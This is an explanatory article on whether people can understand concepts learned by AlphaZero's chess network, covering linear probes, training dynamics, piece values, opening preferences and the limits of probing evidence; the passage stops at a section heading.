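# Can people understand the concepts learned by superhuman game-playing programs?

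## What does it mean to understand a game program's concepts, and why study games?

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, a computer program that taught itself chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory. DeepMind gave it only the rules of each game, with no human games to study and no advice on which pieces are worth more (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaZero then played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in the years that followed, even the best players lost any chance against a modern engine, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Chess World*.

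AlphaZero's skill depends on a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Such a program provides a move and an estimate of which player has the better position, but without reasons, so players have mostly had to guess the reasons from the moves. Researchers have instead looked inside the network for human concepts, which are ideas that players already have and can define, such as king safety. They have also looked for machine-only concepts, which are useful ideas that the network represents but no player has yet recognised or named.

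### From the board to a move

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the chess network. The network receives a position as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, with one cell per square. Twelve of the grids show where the pieces are, one for each of the six kinds of piece on each side. For example, one grid has a 1 wherever the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Castling rights, repetitions, move counters and the seven preceding positions bring the total to 119 grids, or 7,616 numbers. None of these numbers represents who is ahead or whose king is in danger.

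The network transforms them in stages called layers, and the numbers that a layer produces for a given position are its activations. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 layers in its main body, each with 16,384 activations, or 256 for every square of the board. Each layer computes an adjustment from the previous layer's activations and adds it to them. A layer combines information only from nearby squares, so the network needs several layers to work out a bishop's moves along a long diagonal.

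After the twentieth layer, the network splits into two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move. The value head predicts the game's result as a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).

AlphaZero chooses each move by Monte Carlo tree search rather than just playing the move its policy head rates most probable. The search repeatedly simulates possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At each step it picks a move that combines a high probability from the policy head, good values in earlier simulations, and few earlier visits. At the end of the line, the network evaluates the position, and that value is included in the averages for the moves that led there. Over many simulations, visits concentrate on the moves that have kept good values, and the program uses the visit counts to choose its move.

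Training uses the same search, in a loop:

1. The current network, together with tree search, plays games against itself. In the McGrath team's set-up each move followed 800 simulations, with some added randomness so that the games differed.
2. For each position the program stores π, the search's final probabilities over the moves, and z, the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1).
3. Training adjusts the parameters θ so that the policy head's probabilities p come closer to π and the value head's prediction v comes closer to z.
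4. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The quantity that training reduces in step 3 is

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared difference penalises wrong predictions of the result, the logarithm penalises low probabilities on moves that the search favoured, and the term with the constant c keeps the parameters small. The parameters start out random, so the moves in the first games are poor, and the only reliable information in those games is the result, which follows from the rules. But looking ahead usually improves the choice of move, so π is on average a little better than p. Training moves p towards π, and the next search starts from better move probabilities. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training.

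DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the skill does not transfer, so a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. DeepMind has not released these networks, so outside researchers often study Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess program built on the same method.

### How much of the strength is in the network

Most studies examine the network without the search, but the superhuman player is the two together. McGrath and colleagues call AlphaZero superhuman only when its network is combined with search. The Elo scale measures the difference in playing strength, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict their expected score. Counting a draw as half a win, a player rated d points higher should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. Only the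 gaps are meaningful, so ratings from different pools of players are not comparable.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs. AlphaZero and Leela were each entered both with and without search, and their Elo ratings were as follows.

| Program | Policy head alone | Value head alone | Network with 400 simulations |
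|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

For AlphaZero the search is worth 693 points over the policy head, a gap at which the searching version should score about 98%. And 400 simulations is very little. In the match with Stockfish, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and had a minute for each move, so it could look at nearly five million. (Stockfish examined 70 million a second.)

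Though weaker without search, a network can still play well. In the same tournament, a DeepMind network that plays without any search earned a rating of 2299. That network also reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Leela's policy head finished within ten points of it in the tournament, which suggests that the policy head alone could compete with grandmasters at fast chess. AlphaZero's policy head was rated about 500 points lower. More recent networks are stronger still. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a Leela network called BT4 and credits its policy head alone with grandmaster strength, but the one match it reports, five wins out of five against a player rated above 2100, would not establish that.

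A concept found in AlphaZero's network is part of a strong player's first impression of a position, before any search, so connecting it with superhuman play requires a further argument. The training loop provides part of that argument because it trains the policy head to match the results of search. The rest of AlphaZero's advantage comes from search during play, which a study of the network's activations alone will miss.

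### Two definitions of a concept

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the AlphaZero study, gives the more permissive definition, in which a concept is any function, written by the researcher, from a position to a number. Its example is the bishop pair. A bishop moves diagonally and never leaves the colour it starts on, so a player with both bishops can cover the whole board, and most players today count this as an advantage. The function returns 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour and 0 if not. Other concepts return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or a graded score, such as the mobility of one side's pieces compared with the other's.

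This definition requires that somebody can write the function down, but not that the concept is useful or natural. The number of knights minus the number of pawns on the edge of the board, for example, would qualify.

A definition of this kind can be tested with a linear probe. The researcher takes a large set of positions (100,000 in this case), computes the concept's value for each, and records the activations z of one layer. Then she fits weights w and a constant b so that the weighted sum w·z + b best approximates the concept's value. (For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the sum into a probability.) She leaves the network unchanged and scores the probe on positions she didn't use for fitting. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing. The probe has to be simple because an elaborate one could compute the concept on its own,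 and its success would then reveal little about the network.

Even a simple probe needs a baseline, because it may detect a concept that can already be read from the raw input. For example, the input includes a grid marking a player's own bishops, and adding up its cells gives their number. Two bishops nearly always stand on opposite colours, so a weighted sum of the input can in principle detect the bishop pair without any computation by the network. McGrath and colleagues therefore fit the same probes to the input and to an untrained network, and credit the trained network only with the improvement over these baselines.

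The weights w also define a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and moving along it raises the probe's output. A direction that represents a concept is called a concept vector. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, start from these vectors because they are looking for concepts for which nobody can write the function. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means that it helps to solve some task and "unit" means that it is minimal, with nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that to recognise birds. To make the definition testable, they require that a concept be transferable, meaning that a second agent, human or artificial, can learn it and then do better on new problems.

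This definition is stricter about whether a concept is useful and less strict about whether it can be put into words. It also assumes that a single direction can represent a concept, which Schut and colleagues call a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it. They accept that they will miss concepts that the network stores in a more complex form.

Schut and colleagues describe their aim using two overlapping sets, H for human knowledge and M for the machine's knowledge. The overlap contains the shared concepts, H − M the concepts only people have, and M − H the concepts only the machine has. Their example from M − H is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol, which astonished the commentators. A machine's superhuman results can come from computing power, from new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge,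 or from knowledge that people lack. They include only the last two in M − H, which seems right if the aim is teaching, since no one can learn to evaluate five million positions a move.

The two definitions cover different parts of this picture. A probe for a human-written function can show that a human concept lies in the overlap. If the probe fails, the concept may be one that only people have, or the network may store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Whether it succeeds or fails, the probe cannot identify concepts in M − H. The boundary of H is also imprecise. Schut and colleagues estimate H from the games that grandmasters have played, which is a stand-in for what grandmasters know, and they concede that a new concept may be closely related to several old ones.

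### Four senses of "legible"

People who call a network's concepts legible, or open to human understanding, can mean any of four things:

- readable: a simple probe can recover the concept from the activations;
- used: the concept, as the network represents it, affects the network's output;
- describable: somebody can put the concept into words;
- learnable: a person can pick it up and apply it to new positions.

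A concept can meet one of these standards and miss another. The bishop pair takes almost no work to read, as the input grids show, but it is much less clear whether AlphaZero uses it. The nearest evidence concerns imbalance, a Stockfish score that compares the two sides' counts of each kind of piece and rewards, for instance, two bishops against a bishop and a knight. McGrath and colleagues could read imbalance from early layers but not from the last layer before the two heads. When they approximated the value head's output by a weighted combination of six Stockfish concepts, imbalance received a weight close to zero.

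That doesn't settle the matter for the bishop pair, because imbalance covers more than bishops, and early layers may use it to compute something else that affects the output. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the concept. Players tend to have both bishops early in the game, so a direction that tracked the stage of the game would partly predict the pair. To test whether the network uses the concept, one has to intervene by changing the activations along the concept vector and checking whether the output changes as it should. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) takes this approach with networks trained on game records. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, gives the same reason for intervening, which is that a layer may contain a concept that the network's predictions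 don't depend on. But McGrath and colleagues warned in 2021 that a large enough intervention can put the network into a state that no real position produces, and its output may then mean nothing.

The bishop pair is easy to describe, and a beginner can learn it within a minute. But this shows that people can understand AlphaZero's concept only if the direction in its network represents the same idea that human players have, and a good probe score does not guarantee that.

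A concept known only to machines could be learnable without being describable. The method of Schut and colleagues yields no written description of the concepts it finds, and they suspect that a truly new concept might need a new word. They tried to teach such concepts to grandmasters through example positions alone. Which sense of understanding matters depends on the purpose. A player who wants to improve needs concepts that are learnable but doesn't need to know what the network does with them, while someone who wants to predict or correct the program needs to know which concepts it uses.

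### Why games

By 2021 researchers had already found human-like concepts in networks that classify images or process language. Those networks had learned from human photographs, labels and text, so they might have absorbed the concepts from the data. AlphaZero instead learned chess by playing against itself. If it has something like a concept of king safety, that concept did not come from human games and probably arose because it helps in playing chess well. Silver and colleagues found an early hint of this when each of the twelve most popular human openings appeared frequently in AlphaZero's games against itself.

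Researchers still use human data when they measure what a network has learned. McGrath and colleagues chose which concepts to look for and fitted their probes on positions from human games. Some strong chess networks also have human influence in their training. The searchless network in the Ruoss tournament learned from Stockfish 16's evaluations of positions from human games, and Stockfish 16's own evaluation descends from an older version that contained human rules of thumb.

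Chess also has a written record of games going back five centuries, and programmers have turned much of its theory into code. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Stockfish judged positions by a handcrafted function from its first release in 2008 until 2020, when a small neural network became the main evaluation. The handcrafted function had separate terms for concepts such as pawn structure, king safety and the bishop pair, each of them a function from a position to a number. McGrath and colleagues took 93 such scores from Stockfish 8, counting the versions for each side and each phase of the game, and added 116 concepts of their own. Few fields have concepts already written as functions. The record of past games also gives Schut and colleagues a reasonable estimate of H, which would be hard to obtain in medicine or physics.

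Finally, claims about chess are comparatively easy to check. A stronger program can test a proposed idea in minutes, and Elo ratings track strength far beyond the human range. On one list for computer programs, which *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes for 19 April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444. Elo can also distinguish versions of a single program. Schut and colleagues worked with two versions of AlphaZero 75 points apart, a gap at which the stronger should score about 61%. (Their preprint gives 68%, which looks like a mistake.) But Elo is too coarse to measure the effect of a single idea. A grandmaster who learns one new concept might not gain a measurable point from it, so Schut and colleagues counted solved puzzles instead in their study of human learning.

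## Which human chess concepts can be read out of AlphaZero?

McGrath and colleagues recovered many human chess concepts, at least in part, from the activations of AlphaZero's trained network. Their probes could detect whether a player was in check or could capture the enemy queen, and could approximate Stockfish's overall score for a position. The probes did poorly on several concepts about pawns. The team also probed checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at many points during training, and so could estimate roughly when each concept appeared. AlphaZero's openings and a former world champion's analysis of its games provide a partial check on those estimates.

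### The concepts and the positions

Stockfish 8 judges a position by adding up separate terms, including material (the value of the pieces each side has left), mobility (the squares they can move to), king safety (the danger around each king), threats (attacks on enemy pieces) and space (the room a side controls behind its own pawns). It gives each term a middlegame value and an endgame value, then blends them according to how many pieces remain. A king in the centre of the board, for example, is a liability in the middlegame but often an asset once the queens are gone. McGrath and colleagues got their 93 concepts from about a dozen terms by counting the middlegame, endgame and blended values separately, and most terms once for each player and once for the difference between the players. Many of the 93 are closely related, so the number the probes recovered would not mean much by itself.

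An old version of Stockfish was used so that readers could relate the results to the observations in *Game Changer*, a 2019 book on AlphaZero's style by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan.

The 116 concepts the team wrote itself tend to be narrower facts about the board. Examples include whether the player to move is in check, whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, and whether a pawn is pinned to its king, meaning that moving it would expose the king to attack. Some of the 116 require only counting pieces. The mate threat is harder to compute, because the function has to try each of the opponent's possible moves and test whether the king could escape.

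Somebody had to write a program for each of the 209 concepts. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Linkpost Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, described the study as a significant improvement but raised a concern about this dependence, since in fuzzier fields nobody may be able to code the concepts reliably.

The team drew 100,000 human games at random from the archive of ChessBase, a chess database company, took every position in them and removed duplicates. For each numerical concept, they then sampled 100,000 positions for fitting the probe, 30,000 for choosing its settings and 30,000 for scoring it. For each yes-or-no concept, they balanced the sample so that the answer was yes for half the positions. Some of these concepts are rare, so the smallest of their training sets had 50,363 positions.

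The team sampled positions rather than whole games, so the same game could supply positions for both fitting and scoring, and neighbouring positions in a game look much alike. This can hardly have inflated the scores much, because 160,000 positions from 100,000 games is fewer than two per game on average. A more important limitation is that the scores describe how the network represents positions that people reach, and its own games may lead to rather different ones.

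### Fitting and scoring a probe

For a numerical concept with value c, the probe's estimate g(z) is the weighted sum w·z + b of a layer's activations. For a yes-or-no concept it is σ(w·z + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The first part is the squared error over the training positions. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total size of the weights. An ordinary fit would give nearly every one of a layer's 16,384 activations some small weight, and many of those weights would reflect accidents of the sample. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, because a weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The probe therefore relies on the activations that help most. The constant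 λ sets how strong the penalty is. McGrath and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on positions left out of the fitting.

They scored numerical concepts by r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the concept's average over the test positions. Suppose that in four positions the true difference in pawns is −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the probe estimates −1, 0, 0 and 1. The squared errors add up to 2, the squared distances from the average add up to 8, and r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Whenever r² is 0.75, the probe's typical error is half the concept's typical distance from its average. A probe this accurate can rank most positions sensibly, but it can still be badly wrong about individual ones.

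For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the probe's accuracy, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0. The data has equal numbers of yes and no examples, so guessing is right half the time and the score is 2 × accuracy − 1. A probe with 90% accuracy scores 0.8. Without this balancing, a probe for check could be right in most positions by always answering "no". This score and r² both range from 0 to 1 but are not interchangeable. A yes-or-no score of 0.75 means one wrong answer in eight, whereas an r² of 0.75 doesn't correspond to any particular number of wrong answers.

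The team used two baselines, the raw input and an untrained network. The untrained network is included because its first layer already turns the input into 16,384 activations by arbitrary arithmetic, and a probe may find some that happen to track a concept. The team also fitted probes to random labels, which no network could represent. Those probes scored zero at every layer and checkpoint, so the fitting procedure was not producing good scores from noise.

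### What the network learns, when and where

The team repeated this for every concept, at every layer and at many checkpoints over a million training steps. With 209 concepts and 21 layers, counting the raw input as layer 0, each checkpoint required more than 4,000 probes. They show the results for each concept as a surface, which they call a what–when–where plot. The horizontal axes are the training step and the layer, and the height is the probe's score. Two edges of the surface show the baselines, with the untrained network at step 0 and the raw input at layer 0. If the surface is high only away from those edges, training has made the concept easier to read.

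A rise in the surface means that a concept has become easier to recover by taking a weighted sum of the network's activations. When r² for king safety goes up from one layer to the next, the network has done part of the computation of king safety. It has not gained information about the position, because everything it computes follows from the input, and a perfect analyst could work out any of these concepts from the input grids alone.

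Many of the surfaces have a similar shape. The probe's score stays low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps, roughly 3% of the way through training. After that, it climbs steeply over the first layers and levels off, typically by about layer 10. One example is Stockfish's total score, which combines all of Stockfish's other terms. McGrath and colleagues report that from 64,000 steps onwards, a probe on the activations after ten layers predicts the total score with an r² above 0.75, although AlphaZero had no access to any of those terms. A perfect match would be surprising, because AlphaZero is the stronger player and its evaluations should sometimes differ from Stockfish's.

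Some of the rise in scores over the early layers occurs because check and threats to the queen often depend on long lines of attack, which the network needs several layers to trace. The score for mate threats keeps rising through the whole depth of the network. To recognise a mate threat, the network has to take account of the opponent's next move, and McGrath and colleagues read the result as a sign of some one-step planning.

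Material is an exception to the pattern. Like the bishop pair, it can be read almost directly from the input grids, because a weighted sum that gives each pawn 1, each knight 3 and so on already comes close to the material score. The plot therefore cannot show when AlphaZero learned that a queen is worth more than a pawn, and the evidence has to come from the network's output.

The scores may level off because the later layers are choosing a move, or because they compute things for which the team had no concept. For some concepts, including material and threats, the score drops in the later layers or late in training. The 209 concepts therefore describe the first half of the network much better than the second. They are also all static, meaning that each is a function of one position. Schut and colleagues later searched for what they call dynamic concepts, which give a reason for a whole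 sequence of moves.

The team retrained AlphaZero from a different random starting point, and probes of the new network showed the same general picture. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on AlphaZero itself, so Hammersborg and Strümke tested eight yes-or-no concepts on Leela networks with nearly the same design. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2024) reports a "striking similarity" to the original plots. As in AlphaZero, probes could detect check early in Leela's training and threats to each side's queen soon after.

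### The concepts that the probes missed

Several of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues' probes could not read well concern pawns. This seems surprising, because pawns are the most numerous pieces, players have studied pawn structure for centuries, and its features are often easy to see. For instance, a pawn is doubled if it shares a file (a column of the board) with another pawn of the same colour.

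A failed probe may mean that AlphaZero lacks the concept, or that it stores the concept in a form that a weighted sum misses, such as a pattern whose meaning differs between open and closed positions. Stockfish's pawn score is a sum of bonuses and penalties that programmers tuned for Stockfish, and another strong player might divide pawn structure into different concepts.

Hammersborg and Strümke included doubled pawns among their concepts, and found that Leela represented the pawn concepts more strongly in its earlier layers than in later ones. This is evidence against the idea that such networks ignore pawns. The pattern would make sense if the network computes facts about pawns first and then merges them into broader evaluations. Whether a concept can be read also depends on the layer, so it is worth probing all of them.

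An intermediate score is harder to interpret than a very high or very low one. The concept functions are exact, so if the network computed Stockfish's king safety in full, a probe could reach an r² close to 1. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 could come from a network that represents a somewhat different notion of king safety, or one that represents several simpler facts, such as the king's square and the number of attackers, that together predict most of Stockfish's value. McGrath and colleagues therefore describe concepts as being reconstructed "at least in part".

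### Which concepts predict the network's evaluation

To connect the concepts with the network's judgement, the team turned to the value head. They took a handful of human concepts c₁, c₂ and so on and looked for the combination of them that comes closest to the value head's own prediction v:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, as the last step of the value head also does. The fit finds the weights on human concepts that best reproduce the network's evaluations, without using its activations. Repeating the fit at each checkpoint shows how the weights on these concepts change with training.

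The simplest version used only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, in positions where at least one of these differed. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the value of each piece in pawns. They fluctuated early in training and, after 128,000 steps, approached the values beginners learn.

An earlier DeepMind study, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), does give numbers. It fitted the same kind of formula to game results rather than to the value head, using 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at about a second per move. It also trained AlphaZero on altered rules, including a version of chess in which pawns can move sideways.

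| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common textbook values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, sideways pawns | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The bishop comes out slightly ahead of the knight, as most strong players would expect. In the last row, pawns can step sideways, which makes them more useful, so every other piece is worth fewer pawns. There was no human convention for this game that the figures could have been based on, so the agreement in ordinary chess seems to come from the rules of the game, which people and AlphaZero share. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* cautions against treating the figures as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer and less varied than human ones.

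For the broader concepts, McGrath and colleagues used six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. They fitted the formula to networks from three training runs, with three samples of positions for each, which gave them confidence intervals for the weights.

In the untrained network, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space were the first to differ, at 2,000 training steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from about 32,000 steps, when the probes also began to detect many concepts in the activations. Imbalance gained a small weight at 32,000 steps but soon lost it. The position of space in this order is the least certain, because the 2021 preprint listed it among the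 late concepts.

A program that learns from results would plausibly learn the value of material before king safety. An extra queen wins games even between players who otherwise move almost at random, so the link between material and results is visible from the start. An exposed king loses games only if the opponent knows how to attack it. AlphaZero played against itself, so king safety could become important only once it had learned to attack well.

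The weights still need careful interpretation because the six scores are correlated. A side with more space usually has more mobility too, so the fit has to divide the credit between them somehow. A large weight means that the concept helps predict the network's evaluation once the other five are known, not that the network uses the concept to reach that evaluation.

### A former world champion reads the games

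Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study, examined games between four checkpoints of a single training run to judge the play itself. He did this before seeing the other results. Each checkpoint played 100 games against the next one.

The version at 32,000 training steps beat the one at 16,000 in all 100 games. Kramnik thought this was the easiest comparison. The weaker version estimated the value of pieces only crudely and lost because it entered exchanges that left it behind in material. The stronger version valued material soundly.

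The 64,000-step version then won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Kramnik saw the main difference in king safety, especially in positions where the two sides had different kinds of pieces. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own. He added that the stronger version seemed somewhat better in every respect.

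Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps the theme was again the king. The later version was better at telling which attacks would work. It sometimes accepted material that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material. In quiet manoeuvring and in endgames Kramnik saw less of a difference. The later version won 52 of these games and lost 8. (The article reports 20 draws, which leaves 20 of the 100 games unaccounted for.)

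Kramnik's account agrees with the value-head weights on the main point, that AlphaZero learned about material before king safety. The agreement is some evidence for that order because the two methods have little in common. One fits a formula to the network's evaluations of human positions, and the other is an expert's impression of complete games. But Kramnik was only one judge, and he knew who had won the games. He also described the differences in the vocabulary that human players use, so he was very unlikely to identify an improvement that players have no words for.

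### AlphaZero's openings and human history

Opening moves offer another way to follow the network's development, because ChessBase has human games going back to the fifteenth century. White has 20 possible first moves. The spread of preferences among them can be measured by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each move. Entropy is 0 if a player always makes the same move and log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits if all 20 are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally likely moves.

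McGrath and colleagues computed the entropy of AlphaZero's policy head over training and that of human games over the centuries.

| | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of first moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after a million steps | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human play, late twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero treated all first moves alike at the start of training, then narrowed its choice, and late in training came to prefer advancing the queen's pawn two squares (1. d4). People began with an overwhelming preference for the same advance by the king's pawn (1. e4) and only gradually took up other first moves, such as 1. d4.

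The contrast is less deep than it looks. A random network starts at maximum entropy, so its entropy can only fall, while the entropy of the earliest human records is so close to zero that it could hardly fall further. The two series also measure different things, since the human record pools the choices of many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's follows one player from its first random moves. McGrath and colleagues raise this second point and leave the reason for the difference open. They also warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's final preference for 1. d4, because the training games are quick and contain added randomness.

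The timing of the narrowing is more useful, because it can be compared with when the concepts emerged. The policy head's opening preferences stayed roughly uniform for the first 25,000 steps. Then 1. e4 became established within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training. Black's four classical replies to it started with 20% of the probability, because they are four of 20 legal moves, and had 80% by 60,000 steps. Some of the network's preferences were temporary. After both king's pawns had advanced, it briefly favoured pushing the queen's pawn as White's second move, then settled on bringing out the king's knight, which is what most people play.

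This rapid growth in opening knowledge occurred in the same period in which many concepts became readable and the weights for mobility and king safety grew. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed the concepts before it could recognise good openings. The training loop makes that plausible, because the search can favour one opening over another only if the value head can distinguish the resulting positions. No piece can be captured on the first move, so a value head that measured only material could hardly distinguish one first move from another. But everything about the network was improving at the time, so the shared timing cannot establish which change led to which.

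With more training the preferences became very specific, and at this point different runs parted ways. One of the most studied openings is the Ruy Lopez, in which White's bishop comes out on the third move and attacks the knight that defends Black's central pawn. Black can bring out the other knight, which is the Berlin defence, or push the rook's pawn one square to challenge the bishop. Strong players today consider the two about equally good. The policy heads from four training runs gave them these probabilities after a million steps:

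| Training run | Berlin defence | Rook's pawn |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| Second | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| Third | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Two runs ended with a strong preference for the Berlin and two with a strong preference against it. If the moves are about equal, the training loop can probably explain why the preferences are so strong. A small early lead for one move makes the search explore it more, the policy head then learns to give it a higher probability, and the game results do not correct the preference. The split between runs supports the view that neither move is clearly better.

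It also shows that generalising from a single network is risky. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero strongly prefers the Berlin and compares this with the human consensus that the defence is solid. If training had begun from another random starting point, the same program might well have preferred the alternative.

People came to their present view of the Berlin differently. For many years theorists rated it slightly below the pawn move. Kramnik used it successfully in his 2000 world title match against Kasparov. He recalled that engines of the 1990s had evaluated the endgame it leads to as about one point better for White. He trusted his own assessment that Black's only real problems were losing the right to castle and having difficulty connecting the rooks, and modern engines evaluate most of those positions as equal. The AlphaZero run that McGrath and colleagues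 followed most closely adopted the Berlin after about 100,000 training steps.

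## Does a readable concept mean that the network uses it?

A successful probe shows that a researcher can compute a concept, such as king safety, from AlphaZero's activations. It doesn't show that AlphaZero's later layers use the concept, and McGrath and colleagues left that question open for most of the human concepts they could read. Changing the activations and measuring how the program then plays gives better evidence. A study of the board game Hex instead tested whether a program could apply a concept when its game depended on it.

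### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

The grids that AlphaZero receives already determine whether a king is in check, so the network cannot add any information about check. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. If the network computes a layer's activations Z₂ only from earlier activations Z₁, then for any fact X about the position

I(X; Z₁) ≥ I(X; Z₂)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Later layers can lose information or make it easier to extract, but never create it. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is far harder for a person to make sense of.

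A linear probe can only take weighted sums, but the rest of the network isn't limited to them. The network can use information that no linear probe would find, and it can also fail to use information that a probe reads easily.

A concept that takes several layers to compute and can't be read from the untrained network probably appears because it helps AlphaZero predict moves or results. But the network may be using something closely related to the concept rather than the concept itself. For example, most positions with a mate threat have an exposed king with enemy pieces nearby, so a probe for mate threats could score well by detecting only those two facts. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the same correlation holds there.

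A probe can also score too low. McGrath and colleagues imagine a grid in the network with a positive number on the square of any enemy queen that can be captured, and zeros everywhere else. Adding up the grid's 64 cells would recover the concept completely. But the sparsity penalty increases with every nonzero weight. On a square where queens can rarely be captured, a weight would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty, so training sets it to zero and the probe misses the captures there. This may partly explain why the pawn concepts did badly, since there are more pawns than any other type of piece and they are spread over many squares.

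Because a probe's score can be misleadingly high or low, no r² threshold between 0 and 1 can determine whether a concept is present. McGrath and colleagues place more trust in scores that rise sharply from near zero to a high value over a few layers or checkpoints, though they describe this as an intuition. They also suggest examining the positions where a probe fails. If it is accurate in half of the positions and badly wrong in the other half, the network may represent a narrower or slightly different concept, and the failures may help identify it.

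### What the largest errors have in common

They tried this on Stockfish's total score, using the probe at layer 10 after a million training steps. They examined the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

If the errors were noise, the positions should have had no particular feature in common. Even if Black's queen could be taken in a fifth of all positions, a random set of 12 would all have this feature only about once in 240 million tries. McGrath and colleagues also report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not tune the cutoff.

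Their explanation is that the two programs need different things from an evaluation. Suppose that Black's queen has just captured White's queen and White can recapture. A count of the pieces puts White about nine points behind, although the game is roughly level. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't have to account for the recapture, because the search continues through exchanges and applies the function only once they are over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so the network has to evaluate the position as it stands. It would therefore be useful for the network to represent that Black's queen is about to be captured. If the probe's weighted sum picks up some of that information, its estimate will be more favorable to White than Stockfish's score, as it is in the outliers.

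The outliers seem to share something in how the network represents them, beyond having extreme scores. Stockfish's score is extreme in the middle of a queen exchange, and a fitted probe tends to pull extreme values towards the average, which alone would produce large errors in White's favour. But when McGrath and colleagues made a map of the activations in which similar positions lie close together, the outliers formed clusters, and many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained no outliers. A low score was therefore not enough to make a position an outlier.

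The two versions of the study describe the positions slightly differently. In 2021 the team wrote that White could often take the queen without any exchange. In the 2022 article by McGrath and colleagues, White recaptures the queen as part of an exchange. Either way, a difference in evaluation seems a better explanation than noise. But these are 12 positions from one probe, and the team expected this case to be exceptional and many errors on other concepts to be plain failures of the probe. The analysis is also correlational. It suggests that information about an imminent capture is present at layer 10 and gives a good reason why the network would need it, but it doesn't test whether the value head depends on it.

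### Why one concept cannot be changed alone

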